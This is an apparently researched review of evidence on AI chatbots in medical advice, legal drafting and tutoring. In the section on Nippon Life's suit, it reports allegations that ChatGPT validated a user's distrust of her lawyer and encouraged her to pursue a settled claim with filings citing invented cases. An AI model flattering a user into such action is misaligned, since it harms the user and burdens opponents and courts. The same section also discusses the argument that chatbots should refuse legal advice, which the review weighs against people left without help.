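Users who follow a chatbot's medical advice exactly can still be harmed if the advice is unsafe. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four public chatbots in late 2024, using the same web pages as ordinary users. The questions covered general medicine, children's health and women's health, and most were as short as a web search. Fifteen doctors judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

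They rated an answer "problematic" if it was worse than what a qualified specialist would write, and "unsafe" if acting on part of it could harm the patient.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 (mostly version 3.1) | 43.2% |

The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. Several answers recommended giving water to constipated or congested babies, which can kill a young infant. The most common fault was failing to ask for information the answer depended on. All four chatbots failed a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. People in the Oxford trial often left out such details, and the chatbots in this study seldom asked for them.

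Draelos and colleagues estimate that a 5% rate of unsafe answers would mean more than two million a month in the United States, but nobody knows how many people act on them. Only one doctor judged each answer. No doctors answered the same questions for comparison, so the study measures the quality of the advice but not its marginal risk.

*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for 212 health queries written by 34 people at an American university. Doctors rated 76% of the answers accurate and 67% not harmful. However, the organisers gave $1,000 to the participant whose entries scored highest for harm, which may have encouraged people to look for bad answers.

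### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for personal health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its triage, or how it judges how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms, for 960 answers in total. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

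In cases with one clearly correct level of urgency, the model was right on 93.0% of semi-urgent problems but only 35.2% of the mildest ones, where it erred only by recommending too much urgency. For emergencies, it recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%).

Those 64 answers came from only four cases about two illnesses, severe asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (dangerously acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in a further 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Including these answers would lower the error rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

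Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, raise a different objection, which is that the test required a single letter and told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. They ran the same 60 cases through six leading models in four formats. When a model answered in its own words, two other models converted the answer into one of the four triage levels.

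| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely differed between formats, but the error rate on emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Every free-text answer counted as an error had been scored as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Many of these answers included advice to be seen that day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The four-point scale has no category for conditional advice, which appeared in 60% of the free-text answers.

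The direction of the effect varies. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models always recommended emergency care in free text but chose the matching multiple-choice letter at most 6 times in 25. They first concluded that natural conversation improves performance, but withdrew that general claim after testing the original cases.

They didn't test ChatGPT Health, and a product can behave differently from the model inside it. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent the same patient questions to GPT-5.3 by different routes. The model asked for more information in 54% of answers through the developers' interface, which most researchers use, and in 91% through ChatGPT Health. A one-message test therefore leaves out the follow-up exchange that ChatGPT Health nearly always tries to start. Judging by the Oxford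 transcripts, though, patients may not reply with the information the model needs.

This exchange shows that the 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. Comparisons within the original test are more reliable because both sides used the same format. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for the ketoacidosis patient in all 16 versions that described only symptoms. When the researchers added laboratory results, it recommended less urgent care in 5 of 16 versions, sometimes because it treated some of the numbers as reassuring.

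ChatGPT Health handled suicidal patients even less consistently. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, it displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal ones, though normal blood tests have no bearing on the risk of suicide. The banner appeared in only four of 14 such cases. The format of the answer can't easily explain why adding normal results removed the banner.

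Newer models seem to make fewer triage errors, but their errors still matter most in serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of all answers and 8.0% of answers to high-risk questions, while Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3% and 22.0%. Part of the difference between the overall and high-risk rates comes from the triage scale itself, since a model can't recommend too little urgency for a patient who should stay at home.

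### Fewer warnings from better models

As models make fewer medical errors, they also give fewer of some disclaimers that remind users to check for errors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked several generations of models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to an average of 0.97% for the 2025 models.

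They also tested models on medical images and found that more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so this doesn't show that accuracy caused the decline. The reported average disclaimer rate of 1.05% for images in 2025 also seems to leave out Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

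The measured rate of disclaimers depends heavily on how they are defined. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) did, and found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of answers. Statements that the model isn't a doctor have nearly disappeared. Advice to call an ambulance probably helps a patient with chest pain more than such a statement does, but neither study measured whether disclaimers change what people do.

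### Doctors shown wrong advice

Doctors ought to be better than patients at catching a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial that tested how well 44 doctors in Pakistan did this. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

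Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the model's real advice, while the other saw advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the real advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

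If the harm was confined to the three flawed cases, the loss in each was about 28 points, twice the average across all cases. But half the advice was wrong, far more than a doctor would get from a good model. The trial shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better with no advice at all.

If correct advice raises a doctor's score by 7 points over working alone, and wrong advice leaves it 28 points below the score with correct advice, the average benefit is 7 − 28e points, where e is the share of advice that is wrong. Doctors then gain from the model on average as long as it is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Reducing the share of wrong advice from 20% to 5% would raise the benefit from 1.4 points to 5.6, if doctors kept checking the advice as carefully. If they trusted the better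 model so much that each error lowered their score by 60 points instead of 28, the benefit would rise only to 4 points. The patients whose cases the model gets wrong would face the greatest danger, even though the average patient would be better off.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study that gives some idea of how large such a loss can be. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

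Every reader saw the same run of correct suggestions, so the study doesn't show how much of their deference came from that run. Rising competence plausibly increases reliance, but these trials didn't test this directly. A trial could test it by showing one group a string of correct answers and another group a few obvious mistakes, then showing both groups the same subtle error.

Doctors' deference to a model can also be reduced. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained doctors into two groups, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Both groups saw the model's advice, but one also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other models rated the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A signal about which answers to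 doubt gives doctors something to act on, unlike a disclaimer repeated on every answer, but it works only if the other models don't share the first one's mistakes.

### Results in working clinics

Trials with written cases have given mixed results even without planted errors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The median score was 76% for doctors with a model and 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. This repeats the Oxford pattern, with doctors in place of the public. Less experienced doctors may have more to gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions improved their diagnoses of rare blood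 diseases but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

The most encouraging results from real patients come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes in the background and alert them to possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. One clinician told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool had helped her catch a child's heart problem she would otherwise have missed.

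A randomised trial then measured whether patients got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits, and the odds that they rated a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

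The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They also estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though again there may have been no difference. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% would take nearly 11,000 patients per group, more than twice as many as the trial had. The result is compatible with either no benefit or a modest one, which would be well worth four cents per patient.

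The clinicians seem to have made too little use of good advice, which suggests that the tool could have helped more. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts thought that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The doctors in Pakistan had the opposite problem of trusting bad advice too much.

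A study in Nigeria raises doubts about judging medical LLM tools from written notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics examined patients, drafted a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patients, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

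Laboratory tests supported the on-site doctors. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it didn't significantly increase the number of cases found. A plan can be well written and consistent with the notes but miss something the health worker never asked about. The earlier Penda study also relied on reviewers reading records, so the reductions in error it found may partly reflect better notes.

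The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Giving the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

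In both countries the clinician made a plan before seeing the model's advice, so this sensible guard against automation bias doesn't alone explain the difference in results. The quality of the advice probably explains more of it. Experts judged most of Penda's serious alerts sound, and Penda had spent over a year developing the tool in its own clinics. Good results also require users to be able to tell which advice to follow. The traffic lights helped with that in Pakistan, but neither the Oxford participants nor the Nigerian health workers could do it well unaided.

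### Testing the person with the model

A developer who wants to know whether a medical chatbot makes people safer has to test the person and the model together. A score for the model alone leaves out what the user fails to mention, what the user does with the answer, and what the user would have done without the chatbot. For clinicians, a good trial would compare three groups: one with no AI, one with the model's ordinary advice, and one with advice containing a realistic number of errors. Someone who has examined the patients would judge the results.

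Some trials with people are too slow and expensive to keep up with new models, including Active Site's laboratory trial and any trial large enough to detect a change in rare outcomes such as treatment failure. This is much less true of tests with the public. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all, and collected their data in under eight weeks. The doctors' time and the analysis cost more, but a company that releases a health product to millions of people could afford to run such a trial before each major version.

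## Legal drafting by lawyers and by people without one

A lawyer who gets a fluent draft from a model knows how to check it and risks a penalty for not doing so. Someone without a lawyer can get the same draft, but the first reader able to judge it may be the opponent's lawyer or the court. As models get better at drafting, opposing lawyers and courts may have to do more of this checking.

### Trials with law students

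In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 127 students at two American law schools. The six assignments included a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and a non-disclosure agreement. Students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a vLex product for lawyers. OpenAI designed o1-preview to do extra reasoning before it answers. Vincent AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it looks up legal sources first and bases its answer on them.

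LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives detailed results from the working paper. A vLex press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), adds the number of fabrications by students who worked without AI.

| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, four of six tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% | |
| Time saved, five of six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% | |
| Gain in productivity | 38–115% | 34–140% | |
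| Invented cases or facts, all tasks | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The published article puts the significant productivity gains at 50% to 130%. An earlier trial with GPT-4, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professional tone. Students using o1-preview also wrote deeper analysis in three tasks, but the evidence that either tool made their work more accurate was mixed. A reader who takes polish as a sign of care could therefore trust these documents more than their accuracy justifies.

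The invented material was still there when students finished their work, so it reflects their checking as well as the tool. The numbers are small. If o1-preview caused no more inventions than working without AI, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still happen about 12% of the time. Three inventions with vLex's product against four without AI is no evidence of a difference, though vLex advertised the product as inventing less than humans.

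A second trial suggests that it matters when someone uses AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes how four Minnesota law professors asked about 100 students to write a memo summarising a legal rule from five sources. The students who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better memos in less time. They also did better on the next memo, which everyone wrote without AI, but they could consult their first memo and may just have had better notes. Finally, all the students revised their second memo with Gemini, and many made it slightly worse, though they had only 20 minutes, which left little time to check each change.

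### Legal accuracy in 2026

The best recent measure of accuracy is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions, each with a list of requirements for a correct answer, about nine on average. The thirteen models tested were released between February and June 2026 and could search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and its citations checked out.

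The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85.4% of the partial credit. If it had an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine requirements, it would be fully correct only about 23% of the time, so its mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. That would help a lawyer who knew which questions those were. On average, the models were fully correct on 44.2% of the questions in health law but 14.9% in family law, where many people have no lawyer.

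Without search tools, Opus 4.8 was fully correct on only 8.7% of questions. In *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026), none of 21 models scored above 7 out of 100 at recalling citations from memory. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from looking things up, so a chatbot that answers without searching can be far less reliable than the same model with a legal database.

Searching doesn't help if the model chooses a case that fails to support the argument. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (a court's rulings on points of law) belonged in each. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models, most of them small and cheap, still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Demir also tested a different type of model, which returns probabilities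 instead of text. It chose a holding in 30% of those items, but it also wrongly rejected 26% of the items that had a correct answer. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a model of this second type agreed halved the language model's wrong citations, but it also sent more items to a person.

Specialised legal products once did poorly too. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that leading research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about that result because the products tested seem to be older versions. It also describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a current tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw.

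### Counting invented citations

In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a public database of similar decisions. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

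It's tempting to treat the total as a measure of how often AI gets the law wrong. But the number of cases depends on four things:

Recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that someone notices × share that a court writes about

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI or how many inventions go unnoticed, so the number of recorded cases doesn't show how often AI-written filings contain inventions. If court decisions discussed half of the filings that contained inventions, a thousand recorded cases could come from 100,000 AI-written filings with inventions in 2% of them, or from a million with inventions in 0.2%.

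The total also depends on where courts publish their decisions. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, notes that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 12 October were from the United States, and Charlotin says his coverage is particularly good there because court records are easier to get. Self-represented people account for most of the cases, but they may file more AI-written documents than lawyers do, so their majority doesn't show that they are more careless.

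Charlotin's count has begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. He had recorded another 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, though that number will rise. He attributes the drop mainly to better models. That is plausible, because AI use in court filings was still growing early in the year, so a constant error rate should have produced more cases. But judges may also have stopped writing about every fake citation.

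Errors could also be shifting to kinds that are harder to spot. As of 19 October, Demir counts 933 cases in the database in which someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Anyone can use the free tools that Hicks describes to check whether a case exists. But checking whether it supports an argument requires reading and understanding it, which is much harder for someone with no legal training.

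### Cheap to write, expensive to answer

A filing with perfect citations can still waste a lot of time, because the other side usually has to answer it and a judge has to read it and rule on it. American courts also give self-represented people extra help by reading their filings charitably and overlooking technical defects.

The effort of writing a legal filing used to limit how many filings people sent. Suppose a motion takes ten hours to write and five hours to answer, so each hour of writing creates half an hour of work for the opponent. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and the answer still takes five hours, each hour of writing creates ten hours of work for the opponent. The opponent's lawyers can use AI too, but they have to check what they send, and a client pays for their time. Judges have even less room to adjust, because only Congress can increase the number of federal judges.

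Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for signs of this in more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer (a "pro se" litigant) was about 11% for two decades, but had reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* found almost the same rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, and the rise persisted after adjustment for earlier trends. Shah and Levy found that the increase was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, and was essentially absent from patent and securities fraud cases.

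The load on courts grew faster than the number of cases. By spring 2025, self-represented cases had 158% more docket entries (records of events such as motions, replies and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports 41,490 self-represented filings in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly double the earlier average. Twice as many cases with 2.6 times as many entries implies roughly 30% more entries per case. The entries include both sides' filings and the court's own orders, and the figures cover only the 54 district courts with complete records.

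It is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused, and Shah and Levy don't claim a causal effect. They ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes these as complaints by self-represented people. If self-represented filings have nearly doubled, almost half of them are additional, so the 18% with AI-written text would account for well under half of the increase even if nobody would have filed them without AI.

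AI could still be responsible for more of the rise in filings by people without a lawyer than detectors find. A detector can miss text that someone has edited, and people may get advice from a chatbot but write the complaint themselves. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, points to rising consumer debt and defaults, which could also bring more people to court without a lawyer.

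State courts handle most American lawsuits, and AI-written complaints seem to be common there too. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study that found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. The researchers adjusted their detector for legal language because ordinary detectors work poorly on it.

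### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

One American insurer has tried to make a model's developer pay for this kind of burden. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024. The settlement was "with prejudice", which means she gave up the right to bring the claim again. She later raised concerns about its terms with her lawyer, according to Pierga (2026) in *GPT, Esquire*.

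In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Nippon Life Insurance alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a closed case. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) says the chatbot validated her distrust of her lawyer, whom she fired. A court refused to reopen the case in February 2025. Over the following year, she used ChatGPT to draft a new complaint and 44 other filings, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Insurance Sues OpenAI for Practicing Law Without a License* (2026). Several of the filings cited cases that don't exist.

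Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. Epstein Becker Green's *The Case Was Settled but ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* lists three claims: tortious interference with a contract (wrongly causing Dela Torre to break the settlement), abuse of process (using the courts for an improper purpose), and practising law without a licence.

The first claim, interference with a contract, looks difficult because a company normally has to know about the contract and intentionally bring about its breach to be liable, and the knowledge here came from one user's conversation with a chatbot. Law360's case page for *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reported on 20 May that OpenAI had asked the judge to end the suit. OpenAI argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

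*Designed to Cross* argues that the real fault was the product's design, because OpenAI built nothing to make the system refuse when legal information turns into legal advice. Even if all 45 documents had cited real cases, Nippon would still have had to answer them in a dispute it had already settled. Dela Torre needed sound advice that the claim was probably closed, and a model that drafts well doesn't necessarily give it. But a chatbot that refused all legal advice couldn't have warned her either.

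### People who can't afford a lawyer

Refusing would also take help away from people who have no other source of it. The National Center for State Courts' *GenAI revolutionizing court filings* notes that Americans have a right to a lawyer when charged with a crime but not in a civil case. In its example, an Arkansas homeowner paid a contractor $25,000 for bathroom work he never did. A lawyer's fee may not be worth paying to recover that amount, which would leave her to drop the matter or sue on her own. A chatbot given a three-sentence description wrote a decent petition that needed only minor changes.

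There is good evidence that legal help improves people's chances in court. Shah and Levy cite experiments in which it materially improved results, and ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017. It is much less clear that AI provides help that wins cases. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often than others. Some of those may be weak cases that no lawyer would have taken, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't mean that AI made any particular complaint worse.

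More people can get justice even if the success rate stays the same. If 20,000 people sue without a lawyer and 4% win, 800 win. If AI doubles the number of suits and the rate stays at 4%, another 800 people win, and courts and opponents deal with another 19,200 failed suits. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the winners gain, how much the failed suits burden courts and opponents, and on settlements, which this calculation leaves out. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of self-represented cases so far, so a constant rate is a reasonable first guess. In *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin, who has probably read about more fake citations than anyone, told Ochsner that AI has still been a boost for access to justice.

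Many of the people who most need legal help never file anything. Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* explains that defendants in eviction, debt and foreclosure cases often don't appear because they lack time or money or find the process confusing. The court can then rule against them by default, even if the claim is unjust. AI could help some of them respond, but it can also help the people reviewing the claims against them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool that highlights and cites the relevant passages in debt-collection cases. People who used it reviewed cases faster and more accurately. The highlights and citations let reviewers check the tool against the documents. Defendants don't need to know any law to benefit from this kind of review.

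## AI tutoring and the passing on of expertise

Relying on a model can harm a student even when its answers are correct, whereas a correct answer usually helps a patient or a lawyer. Teachers set exercises so that students learn by doing them, and a student who copies a correct answer hands in good work but learns little.

Teaching skill could also matter far outside school, because a model that can identify what a beginner has misunderstood may make all the other information it provides easier to use, including information that helps someone do harm. Researchers have tested AI's effect on students in dozens of studies, but this wider effect is still mostly untested.

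### A plain chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish high school

The best-known evidence of lost learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The experiment ran in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in three grades. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

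The classes differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their notes and textbook. Other classes also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running on GPT-4, which was instructed to help the student solve the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, and required the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

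The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each tool, which together imply these results:

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI for two of the groups | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without AI for anyone | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

GPT Base, a plain chatbot, raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. A rough 95% interval for the exam loss is 1.1 to 9.7 points, so GPT Base probably did harm, but the amount is uncertain. GPT Tutor, a more careful version, more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same, with no detectable learning beyond what students got from a textbook.

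Bastani and colleagues conclude that students using GPT Base were mostly copying its answers. The students' most common message was a request for the answer, and practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy. The chatbot's arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students who followed the working should have caught the arithmetic slips more easily. Misleading answers seem a less likely explanation for the harm to exam results, even though GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for an answer. If its answers had misled students, they should have lost most on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, and the researchers found no sign of this.

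A more accurate model probably wouldn't have solved this. The researchers' estimates imply that on problems GPT Base always got right, it would have raised practice scores by about 36 points instead of 14. The estimated effect on exam scores would still have been slightly negative, at −3.5 points, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. On these figures, greater accuracy mostly widens the gap between how well students do with the model and how well they do alone.

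Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better.

### Two trials with better results

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, mostly ChatGPT, and then tested everyone without it.

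On the first test, the control group averaged 56.3%, and students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. That is 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. On a second test a week later, the AI group scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations, though a 95% interval for that gain would just include zero. The first gain is somewhat inflated because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test, which the researchers estimate accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

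The results seem to differ from those in Turkey because of what students asked for. Students here most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. The few who only had it do the work for them wrote much better essays at first, but their advantage had vanished when they wrote without AI a week later. There were only about seven of them, and students chose how to use the tool, so this comparison is weak on its own. Contractor and Reyes also looked at six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using AI as a tutor instead of a source of answers. Scores were higher afterwards in four of them, which is better evidence that the kind of use matters.

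Because study time was fixed, the result might be more favourable than it would be in ordinary coursework, where students who finish early with AI may not spend the saved time studying. In a Brazilian experiment, students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on it, against 5.8 hours for students without AI. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

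The other encouraging trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), took place in five British secondary schools. It tested LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, on Eedi's online maths platform. When one of the 165 pupils got a question wrong, the platform gave them either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person working alone or LearnLM with a person checking every message before it was sent.

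The most useful result is that pupils solved the first question on the next topic 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. LearnLM clearly did better than the hints, but its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Because people supervised LearnLM and could rewrite its messages, the trial did not test how pupils would fare with the model alone.

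### What 52 studies support

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the research on AI in schools. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for testing cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or similar studies, but the review included only 32 of these. A language model did much of the early screening, so the review may have missed some good studies.

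In the review, AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, and their pupils gained 0.258 standard deviations over pupils with ordinary teaching. In the largest American trial, which covered 6,997 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14, the AI tutor slowed practice and produced no overall gain on a later test.

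Withholding answers isn't a reliable fix either. In one trial with American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. GPT Tutor may therefore have prevented harm as much by using the teachers' solutions and lists of mistakes as by withholding answers. The Turkish experiment can't separate the two effects, because GPT Tutor did both.

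Across 14 other experiments that tested students without AI, Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This makes it unlikely that AI generally damages learning in trials. But in trials, researchers often choose the tool and supervise its use, which they don't do when students use AI for homework.

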